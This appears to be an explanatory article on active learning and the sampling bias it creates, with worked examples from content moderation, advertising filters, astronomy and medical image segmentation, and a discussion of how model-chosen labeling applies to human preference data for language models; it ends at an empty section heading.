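# When the model chooses what people label: skewed datasets in medicine, content moderation and science, and what they teach about human feedback for language models

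## How a model chooses cases for labeling, and how the choice skews the data

Active learning trains a machine-learning model in rounds, with the current model helping to decide which cases people label next. It is meant to save money, because labels often cost far more than the data they describe, especially when only an expert can supply them. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a radiologist needs about an hour to outline the brain tumors in one patient's MRI scans, and that US radiologists earn a median of $219 an hour. Marking every individual sound in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours for each minute of audio, according to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009).

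Few projects can label everything, so they label some cases from a larger pool. Random sampling, the simplest method, gives every case the same chance of being picked, so the labeled set resembles the pool. When a model chooses, it selects the cases whose labels should improve it most, and the labeled set then differs systematically from the pool. Statisticians call this sampling bias. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does in clinical testing, content moderation and scientific cataloguing. The same question now arises for the human judgments that developers use to train language models, because a model can also choose which cases people judge.

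### One round of active learning

The best-known form of active learning is uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases on which the model is least sure of the answer. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave the method its name. They wanted to sort news stories by topic, and most topics are rare. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a topic and the budget covers 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain 500 negative examples and no positive ones, which teaches a classifier nothing about the topic. Their alternative, which they tried on headlines from the Associated Press newswire, ran as follows:

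1. Train a classifier on the labels in hand. At the start these were three headlines known to belong to the topic.
2. Score the pool. The classifier gives each of 319,463 headlines a probability of belonging to the topic.
3. Select the four headlines with probabilities closest to 0.5, two from just above and two from just below.
4. Label those four. In normal use a person does this; in the experiment the researchers looked up the news agency's own keywords.
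5. Retrain on all the labels so far, and return to the scoring step.

After 249 rounds the classifier had 999 labels. In most cases random sampling needed 100,000 or more headlines to reach the same quality, and the largest reduction in labels was about 500-fold. But on six of the ten topics, the classifier with 999 labels also beat one trained on the entire pool, which should not happen if a classifier uses its data well. Lewis and Gale suspected that the cause was their method of selecting words, which worked poorly with large training sets. Part of the measured advantage may therefore come from this weakness rather than from the choice of headlines.

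The selecting model is the model whose scores decide which cases people label. In this experiment it was also the model being trained, but a project can use a small model to select cases for training a large one. Projects that train neural networks usually select cases in batches, since retraining after every label would be impractical. They also tend to start with labels for randomly chosen cases, because an untrained network's scores are meaningless. Wang and colleagues found that most projects then simply rank the pool by score and take as many cases from the top as the budget allows.

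A toy example from Settles shows why this can work. The task is to draw a line separating two overlapping clouds of 200 points each on a plane. A line fitted to 30 randomly chosen labeled points classified 70% of the remaining points correctly, compared with 90% when the 30 points were chosen by uncertainty sampling. Most of the random points fell deep inside one cloud or the other, where labels give little information about the line's position.

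### Three scores for uncertainty

Suppose a moderation model sorts comments into acceptable, insulting and threatening, and we need to decide which of two comments a moderator should see first. The model gives comment A probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the three categories, and comment B probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

The least-confidence score looks only at the most probable answer:

least confidence = 1 − (highest probability)

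Comment A scores 0.5 and comment B scores 0.4, so A goes first. Entropy takes the whole set of probabilities into account:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible answers and the unit is the bit. Comment A scores 1 bit. Comment B scores about 1.37 bits, so now B goes first: the model leans toward one answer but has ruled nothing out. With only two possible answers the two scores always agree on the ranking, and both favor probabilities near 0.5.

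The remaining score needs an ensemble, meaning several models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave the standard version, which goes by the acronym BALD:

disagreement = (entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the individual predictions)

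Here are two more comments, this time with only two possible answers. The first three columns of numbers give the probability that the comment is insulting.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Least confidence | Entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Comment D | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Least confidence and entropy give these comments the same score when computed on the average of the two models' predictions, but the disagreement score separates them. Both models give comment C roughly even odds, while on comment D they confidently predict opposite labels, so one of them must be wrong. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) applied the disagreement score to images of galaxies. It calls a galaxy "informative" only in the sense that its label would help train the model, and an astronomer might well choose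 different galaxies.

### Uncertainty that labels remove, and ambiguity that they do not

Comments C and D illustrate a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty that recurs throughout the dispute. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain it with two examples in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and studying more tosses will not help. This uncertainty is called aleatoric. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up, so that uncertainty is called epistemic. A label is worth paying for when it removes epistemic uncertainty. If moderators split evenly over comment C, another hundred labels on similar comments will also split evenly.

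Plain uncertainty sampling does not separate the uncertainty that more labels could remove from the uncertainty that would remain. Houlsby and colleagues pointed to demonstrations in which selecting by entropy alone kept choosing cases at the boundary between classes or in regions where the labels were noisy. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) therefore proposed selecting cases by the removable uncertainty only, and reported promising results.

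The proposal assumes that someone can measure the removable part of the uncertainty, which is doubtful. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites several studies in which the epistemic and aleatoric components, computed in the standard way, rise and fall together. It also describes how the epistemic score collapses as models grow, even where gaps in the training data persist. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) is less critical, arguing that popular scores can be useful for choosing data even when they are poor estimates of what people take them to measure. According to Wang and colleagues, most medical imaging projects do not attempt to separate the two components, because doing so is difficult and may bring little benefit.

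Calling uncertainty "removable" is also ambiguous unless we say what would remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that two classes may overlap heavily on one measurement but be separable when a second is added. Similarly, a comment that looks ambiguous alone may be clear once the moderator sees the thread. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a starker example with two regions of data. Every label in the first region is a coin flip. The labels in the second are all the same, but a hidden switch determines which label they share. If all the training data come from the first region, a million more cases from there reveal nothing about the switch, while a single label from the second region reveals its setting.

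Young also proves that disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can miss this sort of ignorance. Under one training regime, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty does not change. Under another, it reflects random noise from the networks' initialization. A low disagreement score is therefore weak evidence that the labeled cases cover the range of possible cases.

### How the skew feeds on itself

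When a problem is simple enough, choosing only points near the boundary works very well. For example, if points on a line are negative up to some threshold and positive beyond it, a learner can find the threshold by binary search. It gets the middle point labeled, discards the half that can no longer contain the threshold, and repeats. Dasgupta calculates in *Two faces of active learning* that this takes about 20 labels where random sampling needs a million.

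A small change to the data makes the habit harmful. In an example from Dasgupta and Hsu's *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (2008), the points lie on a line in four groups. The learner must again choose one threshold, classifying everything to the left as negative and everything to the right as positive, but no threshold gets every point right. The table shows the layout, with the third group split to match the paper's error rates.

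| Group, from the left | Share of the data | True labels | Errors at the boundary the learner settles on | Errors at the best boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | negative | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | positive | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | left half negative, right half positive | 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 45% | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

The learner starts with labels for a few randomly chosen points. Since 90% of the data lie in the two outer groups, these points may well all come from there, with negatives on the far left and positives on the far right. A threshold fitted to them falls in the middle of the line, inside group 3. The learner then queries the point nearest the threshold, which is also in group 3, as is every point it queries after that. The threshold moves to the exact spot in group 3 where negative turns to positive, and stays there.

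Group 2 never gets a label because all its points lie well to the left of the threshold. The model classifies them as negative with confidence, and uncertainty sampling skips points the model is confident about. Buying more labels does not help, because they all land in group 3. Even with infinitely many labels, the learner ends up with twice the error it could have had. Random sampling would keep putting about one label in twenty into group 2 and would eventually find the better threshold.

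A random starting sample of ten misses a group that makes up 5% of the data about 60% of the time, and a sample of fifty still misses it about 8% of the time. Real data have many small groups, and Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in high dimensions, where there are more regions where a group could be missed. Lewis and Gale had already seen a milder form of the problem. When their three starting headlines were badly unrepresentative of a topic, the method took a long time to find more examples.

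The learner in this example fails because it judges confidence using only the single best threshold. A learner that kept every threshold consistent with its labels would find that some classify group 2 as positive and others as negative, so it would request labels from that group. Dasgupta describes algorithms that do this and provably avoid the failure. An ensemble is a rough substitute, but if all its members place their threshold near the middle of the line, they will agree about group 2 and all be wrong.

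### What "skewed" can mean

People who argue about skewed data are often arguing about different things, and the remedies differ too.

The most obvious skew is in the proportions of the classes. A set chosen to find rare news topics deliberately contains far more of them than the newswire does. Anyone who knows the true proportions can detect this skew by counting. It is also less common than its reputation suggests. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (Prabhu, Dognin and Singh, 2019) reports 2,304 experiments on eight large text collections. With an older kind of classifier, single batches often leaned toward some classes, but the imbalances evened out over the rounds, leaving the final sets close to balanced. The collections were themselves balanced, though, so the result is only weak evidence about rare classes.

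Missing regions are harder to detect. In the four-group example, the proportions of positive and negative labels could look unremarkable while a twentieth of the data has no label at all, and nothing in the labeled set would reveal the gap. Van Tulder and Loog (2022) argue in *On the reusability of samples in active learning* that every active learning strategy must undersample some areas, because a fixed budget that buys extra labels in one area buys fewer in others. How much damage this does depends on whether the undersampled areas matter and who they matter to.

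The model's choices can also concentrate hard or odd cases. Every region may have some labels, but borderline cases are overrepresented. Prabhu and colleagues measured this by checking what share of a standard classifier's support vectors, the cases that fix its boundary, appeared in the chosen sets. Across four datasets the share was between 45% and 86%, against 9% to 21% by chance. They considered this a desirable bias, since those cases matter most for drawing the boundary. But a case can also be hard because something is wrong with it. A patient's movement can blur an MRI scan and metal can streak a CT scan, and a model may well be unsure about both. A set full of borderline and damaged cases is also a poor test set, because a model's error rate on it will differ from its error rate in the clinic.

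### Human feedback, and where selection enters

Language models learn part of their behavior from human judgments. The usual unit is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a judgment of which is better. Developers use the pairs in two main ways. They can train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

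P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In place of a score it uses β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the language model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from that copy. An LLM judge, a language model that gives the preference labels in place of a person, can supply the judgments in either method.

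Selection can occur when choosing which prompts to use, which two of many possible answers to pair, and which pairs to send to a person rather than to an LLM judge. The same mathematics applies to these comparisons with little change. Houlsby and colleagues showed in 2011 that learning preferences between pairs of items can be treated as a classification problem, and applied their disagreement score to it.

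These difficulties may also arise with reward models. If a reward model scores two answers 1.1 and 1.0, it predicts about a 52% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one; if the scores are 3 points apart, it predicts about 95%. Uncertainty sampling picks the near-tie, which may be a pair the reward model has not yet learned to judge or one that people would also call a tie. Suppose the early labels happen to favor long answers, and the reward model learns to predict with high confidence that people prefer the longer one. Uncertainty sampling will then pass over pairs with a large difference in length and select pairs of similar length, which cannot correct the mistake. Unlike a fixed archive of scans, the pool of answers can also change during training, because the language model being trained can write them.

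### Three views of the problem

Some researchers would let the model choose. They want the skew, since a representative sample uses most of its labels on cases the model already gets right, and results like those of Lewis and Gale are hard to give up when experts charge by the hour.

Others would sample at random unless there is a strong reason not to. A random set may need more labels, but it serves any model and any later purpose, and it keeps turning up cases that nobody thought to look for. Dasgupta and Hsu's example is the kind of problem that worries people who prefer random sampling.

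A compromise is to let the model influence which cases are labeled but leave some of the choice to chance. Every case has a nonzero probability of being selected, which the project records. Importance weighting then weights each labeled case by the inverse of that probability, which corrects the skew on average.

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions, most of which evidence can answer:

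- Do uncertain cases teach the model, or do they mostly add label noise, meaning errors and disagreement in the labels that people give?
- Can labels chosen by one model train a different one? Models go out of date faster than expensive labels do.
- Can a set chosen by disagreement measure accuracy? Lewis and Gale themselves wrote that estimating a classifier's quality from a sample that is not random would need new methods.
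- What happens to confident errors, the cases a model gets wrong while being sure it is right?
- For language models, does choosing preference pairs by uncertainty beat choosing them at random?

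## The case for letting the model choose

OpenAI found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts it sampled, and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, 10,000 randomly chosen prompts will contain about four examples of self-harm and one or two hateful threats. Collecting 100 hateful threats this way would take nearly 600,000 labels, almost all of them on harmless text.

People who favor letting the model choose start from numbers like these. Random sampling wastes labels and may also make them worse. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), who describe an advertising filter at Google in *Enhancing User Safety*, note that human raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when almost everything they see is inoffensive. On this view, a project should pay for a skewed dataset that does not resemble the traffic at all.

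### OpenAI's moderation system

The OpenAI figures come from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the classifier behind the company's moderation service. The classifier scores each text separately in eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and the most severe forms of the first three.

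To find training examples, OpenAI drew a large random batch of text from its production traffic, masked personal information and scored the batch with its latest model. Three streams then picked texts from the batch in parallel:

- A random stream kept part of the training data in line with real traffic.
- A high-scoring stream picked at random among texts that scored above a threshold in some category and were therefore likely to be harmful.
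- An uncertainty stream picked the texts with scores closest to 0.5.

OpenAI then merged the streams and sampled from them, weighting groups of texts by the square root of their size. A group 100 times as large as another got only 10 times the weight, so common kinds of text did not crowd out the others. The paper does not describe the metadata used to form the groups.

Markov and colleagues tested the whole procedure against random sampling. Both arms began with 6,000 labeled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 production texts, the method under test chose about 2,000 of them for labeling, and the researchers retrained the model. The table shows the share of chosen texts in each category, and a text can fall into several.

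| Category | Random sampling | Three streams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
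| None of these | 96.57% | 59.54% | |

About 40% of the texts from the three streams were undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The ratios for the rarest categories are rough, though. If the random sample contained 6,000 texts, 0.03% is two hateful threats, and one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio to about 13 or 40.

The selected texts also produced better models. OpenAI measured this on about 5,500 production texts, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when a model ranks every harmful text above every harmless one. After three rounds, the three-stream arm had improved more than the random arm in all eight categories, and the paper reports an improvement of up to tenfold for rare ones. But at the rates OpenAI observed in prompts, 5,500 random texts would contain about two examples of self-harm and one hateful threat. The paper does not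 say whether OpenAI enriched the validation set too. If it didn't, the scores for those categories are based on only a few harmful texts.

A bigger gap is that OpenAI only tested the three streams together. The high-scoring stream could account for most of the harmful texts and perhaps for most of the improvement. If so, we learn little about uncertainty sampling from the experiment. The random stream may also have mattered, since only it can pick up harmful texts that the model scores low. Markov and colleagues call their strategy "quite simple" and leave comparing strategies to future work.

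They also found that the classifier had learned to treat some harmless phrases as signs of hate. Where they give a cause, it is public data, although the errors might look like the result of skewed selection. The classifier tended to flag the phrase "all immigrants" even on its own. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful, and all 21 came from a published test suite for hate-speech detectors. The classifier also gave high hate scores to texts containing a # sign, which the researchers attributed to academic collections of short tweets.

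Selection could not supply all the examples OpenAI needed. A model can only pick out likely self-harm content if it has already learned something about what such content looks like. OpenAI struggled to find initial public examples of self-harm or graphic violence, so it had its language model GPT-3 write some. After several rounds of selection, a few subcategories still had very few examples, so OpenAI generated more and sent them to people for labeling.

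### Likely cases or uncertain ones

*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) makes the comparison missing from OpenAI's paper, but for a different kind of task. One task was to find duplicate questions on Quora, where about one in 300,000 possible pairs in the training pool is a duplicate. The other was to find Wikipedia sentences that answer a given question, where about one pair in 53,000 is a match. Each strategy for choosing pairs to label got the same number of labels. The paper reports results as average precision, which is essentially the measure OpenAI used, written as a percentage.

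| Strategy | Duplicates found in 232,100 labels | Average precision | Answers found in 16,640 labels | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 2.8% | 1 | 1.3% |
| Highest score | 103,181 | 32.4% | 757 | 15.1% |
| Most uncertain | 87,594 | 32.5% | 742 | 20.1% |

Picking the highest-scoring pairs found more positives on both tasks than picking the most uncertain ones, but the uncertain pairs trained an equally good model on one task and a better model on the other. The number of positives therefore cannot fully explain how well a model performs. The researchers checked this by giving a model every positive in the pool, which no real project could do, and filling the rest of the training set with random negatives. Average precision reached only 22.2% for duplicates and 9.1% for answers. A model also needs negatives that look almost like positives, and picking uncertain pairs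 finds these.

These were simulations that reused existing labels and treated a pair as negative unless those labels implied it was positive. When the researchers checked 50 of the uncertainty-trained model's apparent false positives by hand, only 32% were real errors, so the scores probably understate how well the model did.

Lewis and Gale had compared the same two strategies on their news headlines. With 999 labels, uncertainty sampling clearly beat picking the highest scores on nine of the ten topics. They warned that high-scoring cases tend to be redundant, and that picking them works less well as the classifier improves.

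However, uncertainty can be a poor guide to rare cases. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a deployed tool for sorting job applicants' CVs, simulated four ways of choosing which CVs to label, in sets of 12 to 120. Uncertainty sampling picked only one top-tier CV, and 82% of its picks were irrelevant. It also ranked applicants slightly worse than the other three methods, two of which were random. But it was the only method that never dropped a relevant CV, while random selection dropped 3% to 4% of them.

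Mussmann and colleagues saw something similar in early rounds when their starting set had too many positives. Nearly all the examples with uncertain predictions were negative, and the problem went away only as labels accumulated. A project that can collect only 120 labels may end before that happens.

A project in this position can use its model to find examples of the missing class. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) classified comments on US news coverage of LGBTQ+ topics, and its first models did poorly on negative and neutral comments, which were scarce. The researchers had people label 900 comments that the model had placed in those two classes with the highest confidence. The model improved, especially on neutral comments.

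### A few hundred expert labels at Google

The most striking recent claim comes from Google's advertising business. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method for detecting ads that break policy, such as clickbait:

1. A language model that has seen only a description of the policy, and perhaps a few examples, labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign.
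2. The system clusters the two groups separately and looks for places where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, since the model is probably confused there.
3. Within each overlap, it finds pairs of ads that lie very close together but have different labels, and sends them to experts. If there are too many, it favors pairs that cover more of the space.
4. Google uses some of the expert labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to evaluate it. The process repeats until the model stops improving.

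The researchers compared models trained this way with models trained on about 100,000 crowd-worker labels. They used two tasks, one easier than the other, and two sizes of model. The curated sets contained 250 to 450 expert labels. The scores are Cohen's kappa values, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Agreement with experts | Easier task | Harder task |
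|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, curated expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, curated expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved a great deal. The smaller one performed about as well as its crowd-trained version, but with far fewer labels. These experiments reduced the training data by a factor of roughly 220 to 400. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production models, for which the post gives no scores.

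Google chose better ads and used better labelers at the same time. It also changed the class balance, from about 5% positive to about 40%. The post does not report what happens when experts label a random set, or when crowd workers label the curated one, so we cannot tell exactly how much of the gain came from each change.

A crude check is to compare each model's performance with the quality of the labels it learned from. The larger model trained on crowd labels reached 61% of the crowd's agreement with experts on the easier task and 56% on the harder one. With expert labels, it reached 69% and 49% of the experts' agreement with one another. By this measure, better labels could account for most of the improvement in accuracy. Krause and Chang's experience is consistent with this, since they needed expert agreement above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably.

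Selection probably matters more for the cost. Fewer than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic are clickbait, so a random set of 450 would contain four or five examples at most. A project can afford experts only if it needs few labels, and those labels must include enough positives. Still, a simpler method might have worked as well. Experts could have labeled a random sample of the ads that the first model classified as clickbait.

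Another problem is that Google evaluated the models on curated ads, which come from the places where a model was confused. The scores therefore do not measure how the models would perform on ordinary ads.

### Filters in live use

Results from live systems are impressive but harder to attribute to any one cause. Kumar and colleagues describe a filter for ads that become offensive next to a particular search, such as a "night out" dress shown to someone who wants a graduation dress for an eight-year-old. Google started with a small set of ads that people had labeled offensive, linked ads with similar images or landing pages, and spread the label from the known examples to the ads linked to them. It used the results to find borderline cases, and people labeled several thousand of these to train a large model. That model then labeled millions more to train a smaller, faster one.

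In a live test, the new filter cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80%, with no rise in false alarms. Google replaced the model and the training data together, so the figure does not isolate the benefit of finding rare examples. An automated rater built on Google's own Gemini model judged the results, although in disputed cases an expert panel had agreed with it more often than with individual experts. The method selects examples by their resemblance to known violations, not by uncertainty, so it could miss an offensive ad that looks like none of them.

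Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, uses a system called Sentinel to detect early signs of child endangerment. Roblox (2025) says that trained analysts review the cases Sentinel flags and that their decisions feed back into its training sets. According to InfoQ (2025), the system led to more than 1,000 official reports to the authorities in its first few months. That is a strong argument for sending likely cases to people first. But this feedback loop resembles only the high-scoring stream of OpenAI's three. If Sentinel misses a case, no analyst reviews it through this route, so the loop cannot correct the mistake.

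### Repairing a star catalog

So far the alternative to letting the model choose has been a representative random sample, but many scientific projects have no such sample. They start with labels that earlier researchers collected for other reasons. Astronomers, for example, know most about bright, nearby stars. In *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias*, Richards, Starr and colleagues (2011) trained a classifier on 1,542 well-studied variable stars (stars whose brightness changes over time) and applied it to 50,124 stars from another survey.

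The results were poor. The classifier gave its top class a probability of at least 0.5 for only 14.6% of the stars. It assigned 9,109 of them to a rare type that pulsates in two ways at once. A different survey had found just 91 stars of that type among nearly 17,000 related stars. The new survey's measurements were noisier than the training data, and noisy measurements resembled that type more than any other.

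The researchers then let the classifier help choose stars for people to examine, using this score:

score = (sum over unlabeled stars of similarity to the candidate × classifier's uncertainty) / (1 + total similarity of labeled stars to the candidate)

A candidate star scores highly if it resembles many unlabeled stars that the classifier is unsure about and few stars that already have labels. Plain uncertainty sampling might pick a star that resembles no others, but this rule would give it a low score. The team drew stars at random with probability proportional to their scores, after lowering the scores of stars that people probably couldn't classify.

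Over nine rounds, 11 people examined 615 stars and agreed on usable labels for 415. Adding those 415 stars to the training set raised agreement with an existing catalog from 65.5% to 79.5%, and the share of confident classifications from 14.6% to 42.9%. The number of supposed double pulsators fell from 9,109 to 442. One volunteer also noticed that many of the selected red giants varied only slightly and over short periods, which led the team to add three missing classes.

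The catalog's labels came largely from another classifier, so agreement with it is not the same as accuracy. The researchers also didn't compare model selection with random selection on this survey, and any labels from it would probably have helped. They did make that comparison in a smaller experiment, where they split the well-studied stars into training and test sets and deliberately left the training set short of stars with fast, faint variation. The classifier's error rate was 28.9%. Adding 100 labels lowered it to 25.5% when the model chose the stars and to 28.0% when they were chosen at random. Weighting the existing examples to match the test set, without new labels, lowered it only to 28.5%, and weights cannot help with a kind of star that the training set does not contain.

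However, the comparison favors model selection, because each method's test set left out the 100 stars it had queried. If the original classifier had been wrong about 52 of those 100, leaving them out would have lowered the error rate to 25.5% even if the model had learned nothing from them. Part of the gain is probably real. A version of the rule that ignored uncertainty and picked underrepresented stars did equally well. The underrepresented stars were the fast-varying ones, and the original classifier was wrong about 36% of them. Removing 100 stars with that error rate would lower the overall error rate only to about 27.8%.

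### Rare failures in human feedback

The argument from rarity also applies to language models when developers want feedback on rare behavior. Suppose one answer in 5,000 encourages self-harm. Among 10,000 random preference pairs, about four will contain such an answer, so people will have almost no chance to mark it as worse. A moderation classifier like OpenAI's could search millions of answers for likely examples. Unlike astronomers, developers can also write prompts designed to provoke the behavior.

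The argument is weaker for ordinary preferences. When people compare two answers, they usually prefer one of them, so neither outcome is rare, and a random pair is less likely to be wasted than a random harmless prompt. Letting the model choose can therefore reduce the labeling needed only by finding more informative pairs. There is some precedent in mathematical reasoning, where OpenAI estimated a 2.6-fold gain from letting a model choose which solutions to label step by step, though a larger model supplied the labels instead of people.

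## The case for random sampling as the default

People who favor random sampling think a project should choose which cases to label at random unless it has good evidence that letting a model choose will save money on that project's data. Published savings vary too much between datasets to rely on, and a project cannot measure its own saving without spending much of the money it hoped to save. The saving also often disappears when the model's choices are compared with a sensible version of random sampling instead of a careless one.

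The complaint dates back to at least 2011, when Attenberg and Provost's *Inactive Learning?* discussed why practitioners had been slow to adopt active learning despite a large research literature promising cheaper models. One difficulty they described was extreme class imbalance. The year before, they had proposed spending the labeling budget on having people search for examples of a rare class instead of labeling whatever a model picks. The best recent evidence for the sceptics comes from medical scans and relies on a similar idea.

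### The validation paradox

Suppose a hospital can afford expert labels for 450 small blocks of scans and wants to know whether a model should choose the blocks. It would have to label one set chosen by the model and another chosen at random, then compare the results. Even if the sets share their first 90 blocks, the hospital would need 810 labeled blocks to compare these two methods, and 2,970 to compare eight.

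Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025), in *nnActive*, call this the validation paradox: testing active learning on a real project defeats the purpose of using it. The problem is a little less severe than it looks from the numbers, because the hospital keeps every label and can train its final model on all of them. But by then it has paid for the labels that active learning was supposed to make unnecessary. Most projects therefore have to rely on published comparisons, so the quality of those comparisons matters a lot.

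### Four faults in the published comparisons

These comparisons concern segmentation, which means marking the parts of a scan that belong to each organ or tumor. A 3D scan consists of voxels, the equivalent of pixels, and a CT scan of the upper body can contain more than 125 million of them. Researchers call the structures of interest the foreground and everything else, including the air around the patient, the background.

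Lüth and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies of active learning on 3D scans and found four recurring faults:

- The studies covered too few settings. Half of them used only one or two medical datasets, and most tried a single labeling budget, although a method that wins at one budget can lose at another.
- Most trained 2D models on individual slices and threw away the surrounding scan. A better-configured model needs fewer labels however people choose them, so a gain measured on a weak model may not carry over to a good one.
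- The random baseline was too weak. Blocks or slices picked purely by chance often contain nothing but background, and large organs crowd out small ones. Only one of the eight studies tried a random method adapted to 3D scans, and it concluded that random sampling might be enough for many uses.
- They measured labeling cost in voxels or slices, as if an expert needed as long to label a block of air as a block containing three organs.

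The weak baseline matters most for the sceptics' argument. If half of a random sample shows only air, a model can beat random sampling just by selecting images of areas inside the patient's body.

### What happened against a better baseline

Lüth and colleagues then ran a comparison designed to avoid these faults. They used four public datasets, covering the heart, the abdomen, the hippocampus (a part of the brain) and the kidneys, with three labeling budgets for each. Every experiment started with a fifth of its labels, which covered each structure at least twice, and added the rest in four equal rounds. After each round they retrained an ensemble of five networks from scratch, and they repeated each experiment four times. In all, they trained more than 7,500 networks.

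They compared eight ways of choosing blocks. Five relied on the model's uncertainty. One of these ranked blocks by entropy, one ranked them by the disagreement score BALD, and three added random noise to one of these scores so that the chosen blocks would be less alike. The other three were plain random sampling and two improved versions of it, one requiring about a third of the blocks to contain foreground and the other about two-thirds. For each foreground block, the program picked a structure at random and centered the block on it or its border.

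This imitates an annotator who skims a scan for a kidney and outlines part of it. The researchers argue that this is realistic because tracing a structure takes much more effort than finding roughly where it is. That is plausible for a kidney, but less so for a small tumor a radiologist might overlook.

The table shows final Dice scores for the smallest and largest budgets. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the combined size of the two outlines. A score of 100 is a perfect match. "Improved random" is the version with two-thirds guaranteed foreground. The last column shows the score of a model trained with every voxel labeled.

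| Task | Blocks labeled | Plain random | Improved random | Entropy | Disagreement | Everything labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, 3 structures | 150 | 80.3 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 91.0 |
| | 450 | 86.3 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| Abdomen, 15 organs | 200 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 39.2 | 34.1 | 86.0 |
| | 2,500 | 75.5 | 83.8 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 86.0 |
| Hippocampus, 2 parts | 100 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
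| | 300 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| Kidney, tumor and cyst | 200 | 39.2 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 44.0 | 70.5 |
| | 2,500 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 68.7 | 67.6 | 70.5 |

Across all datasets and budgets, each of the five uncertainty methods beat plain random sampling much more often than it lost. There were exceptions, such as the disagreement score on the abdomen. None of the five reliably beat improved random sampling. Entropy, the best of them overall, beat it in seven of the 12 combinations of dataset and budget but had a lower average score (74.7, compared with 76.9 for improved random sampling and 69.0 for plain random sampling).

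These averages include large differences in both directions. Entropy scored 32 points below improved random sampling with 200 blocks from the abdomen, but 13 points above it with 2,500 blocks from the kidney scans.

On the abdomen, entropy sampling kept selecting similar blocks and rarely included the adrenal glands, two small organs above the kidneys. Some of the resulting models scored zero on them. The learner in Dasgupta and Hsu's four-group example fails similarly. The improved random baseline avoids the problem because it is as likely to select a small organ as a large one.

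On the kidney scans, the data selected by the improved baseline included plenty of kidney but too few kinds of background, so the model marked kidneys and tumors where there were none. But the uncertainty methods did select the background that confused the model.

So the study shows that active learning can produce a large gain or a large loss, and a project could not easily have told which from the size of its budget. A sceptic might add that the result also depends on settings that a project cannot tune without more labels. With 2,500 blocks from the abdomen, entropy scored 72.0 when the researchers doubled the number of blocks per round and 83.1 when they halved it. Improved random sampling, which does not need rounds because no model chooses the blocks, scored between 83.7 and 83.9 in every case.

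Lüth and colleagues conclude that improved random sampling may be enough in many practical situations. Random sampling also avoids retraining between rounds of labeling, so experts can do all their labeling in one stretch instead of waiting for each new model. For projects that use active learning, the researchers recommend smaller batches and longer training, both of which improved results but required more computing.

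### Work that voxel counts hide

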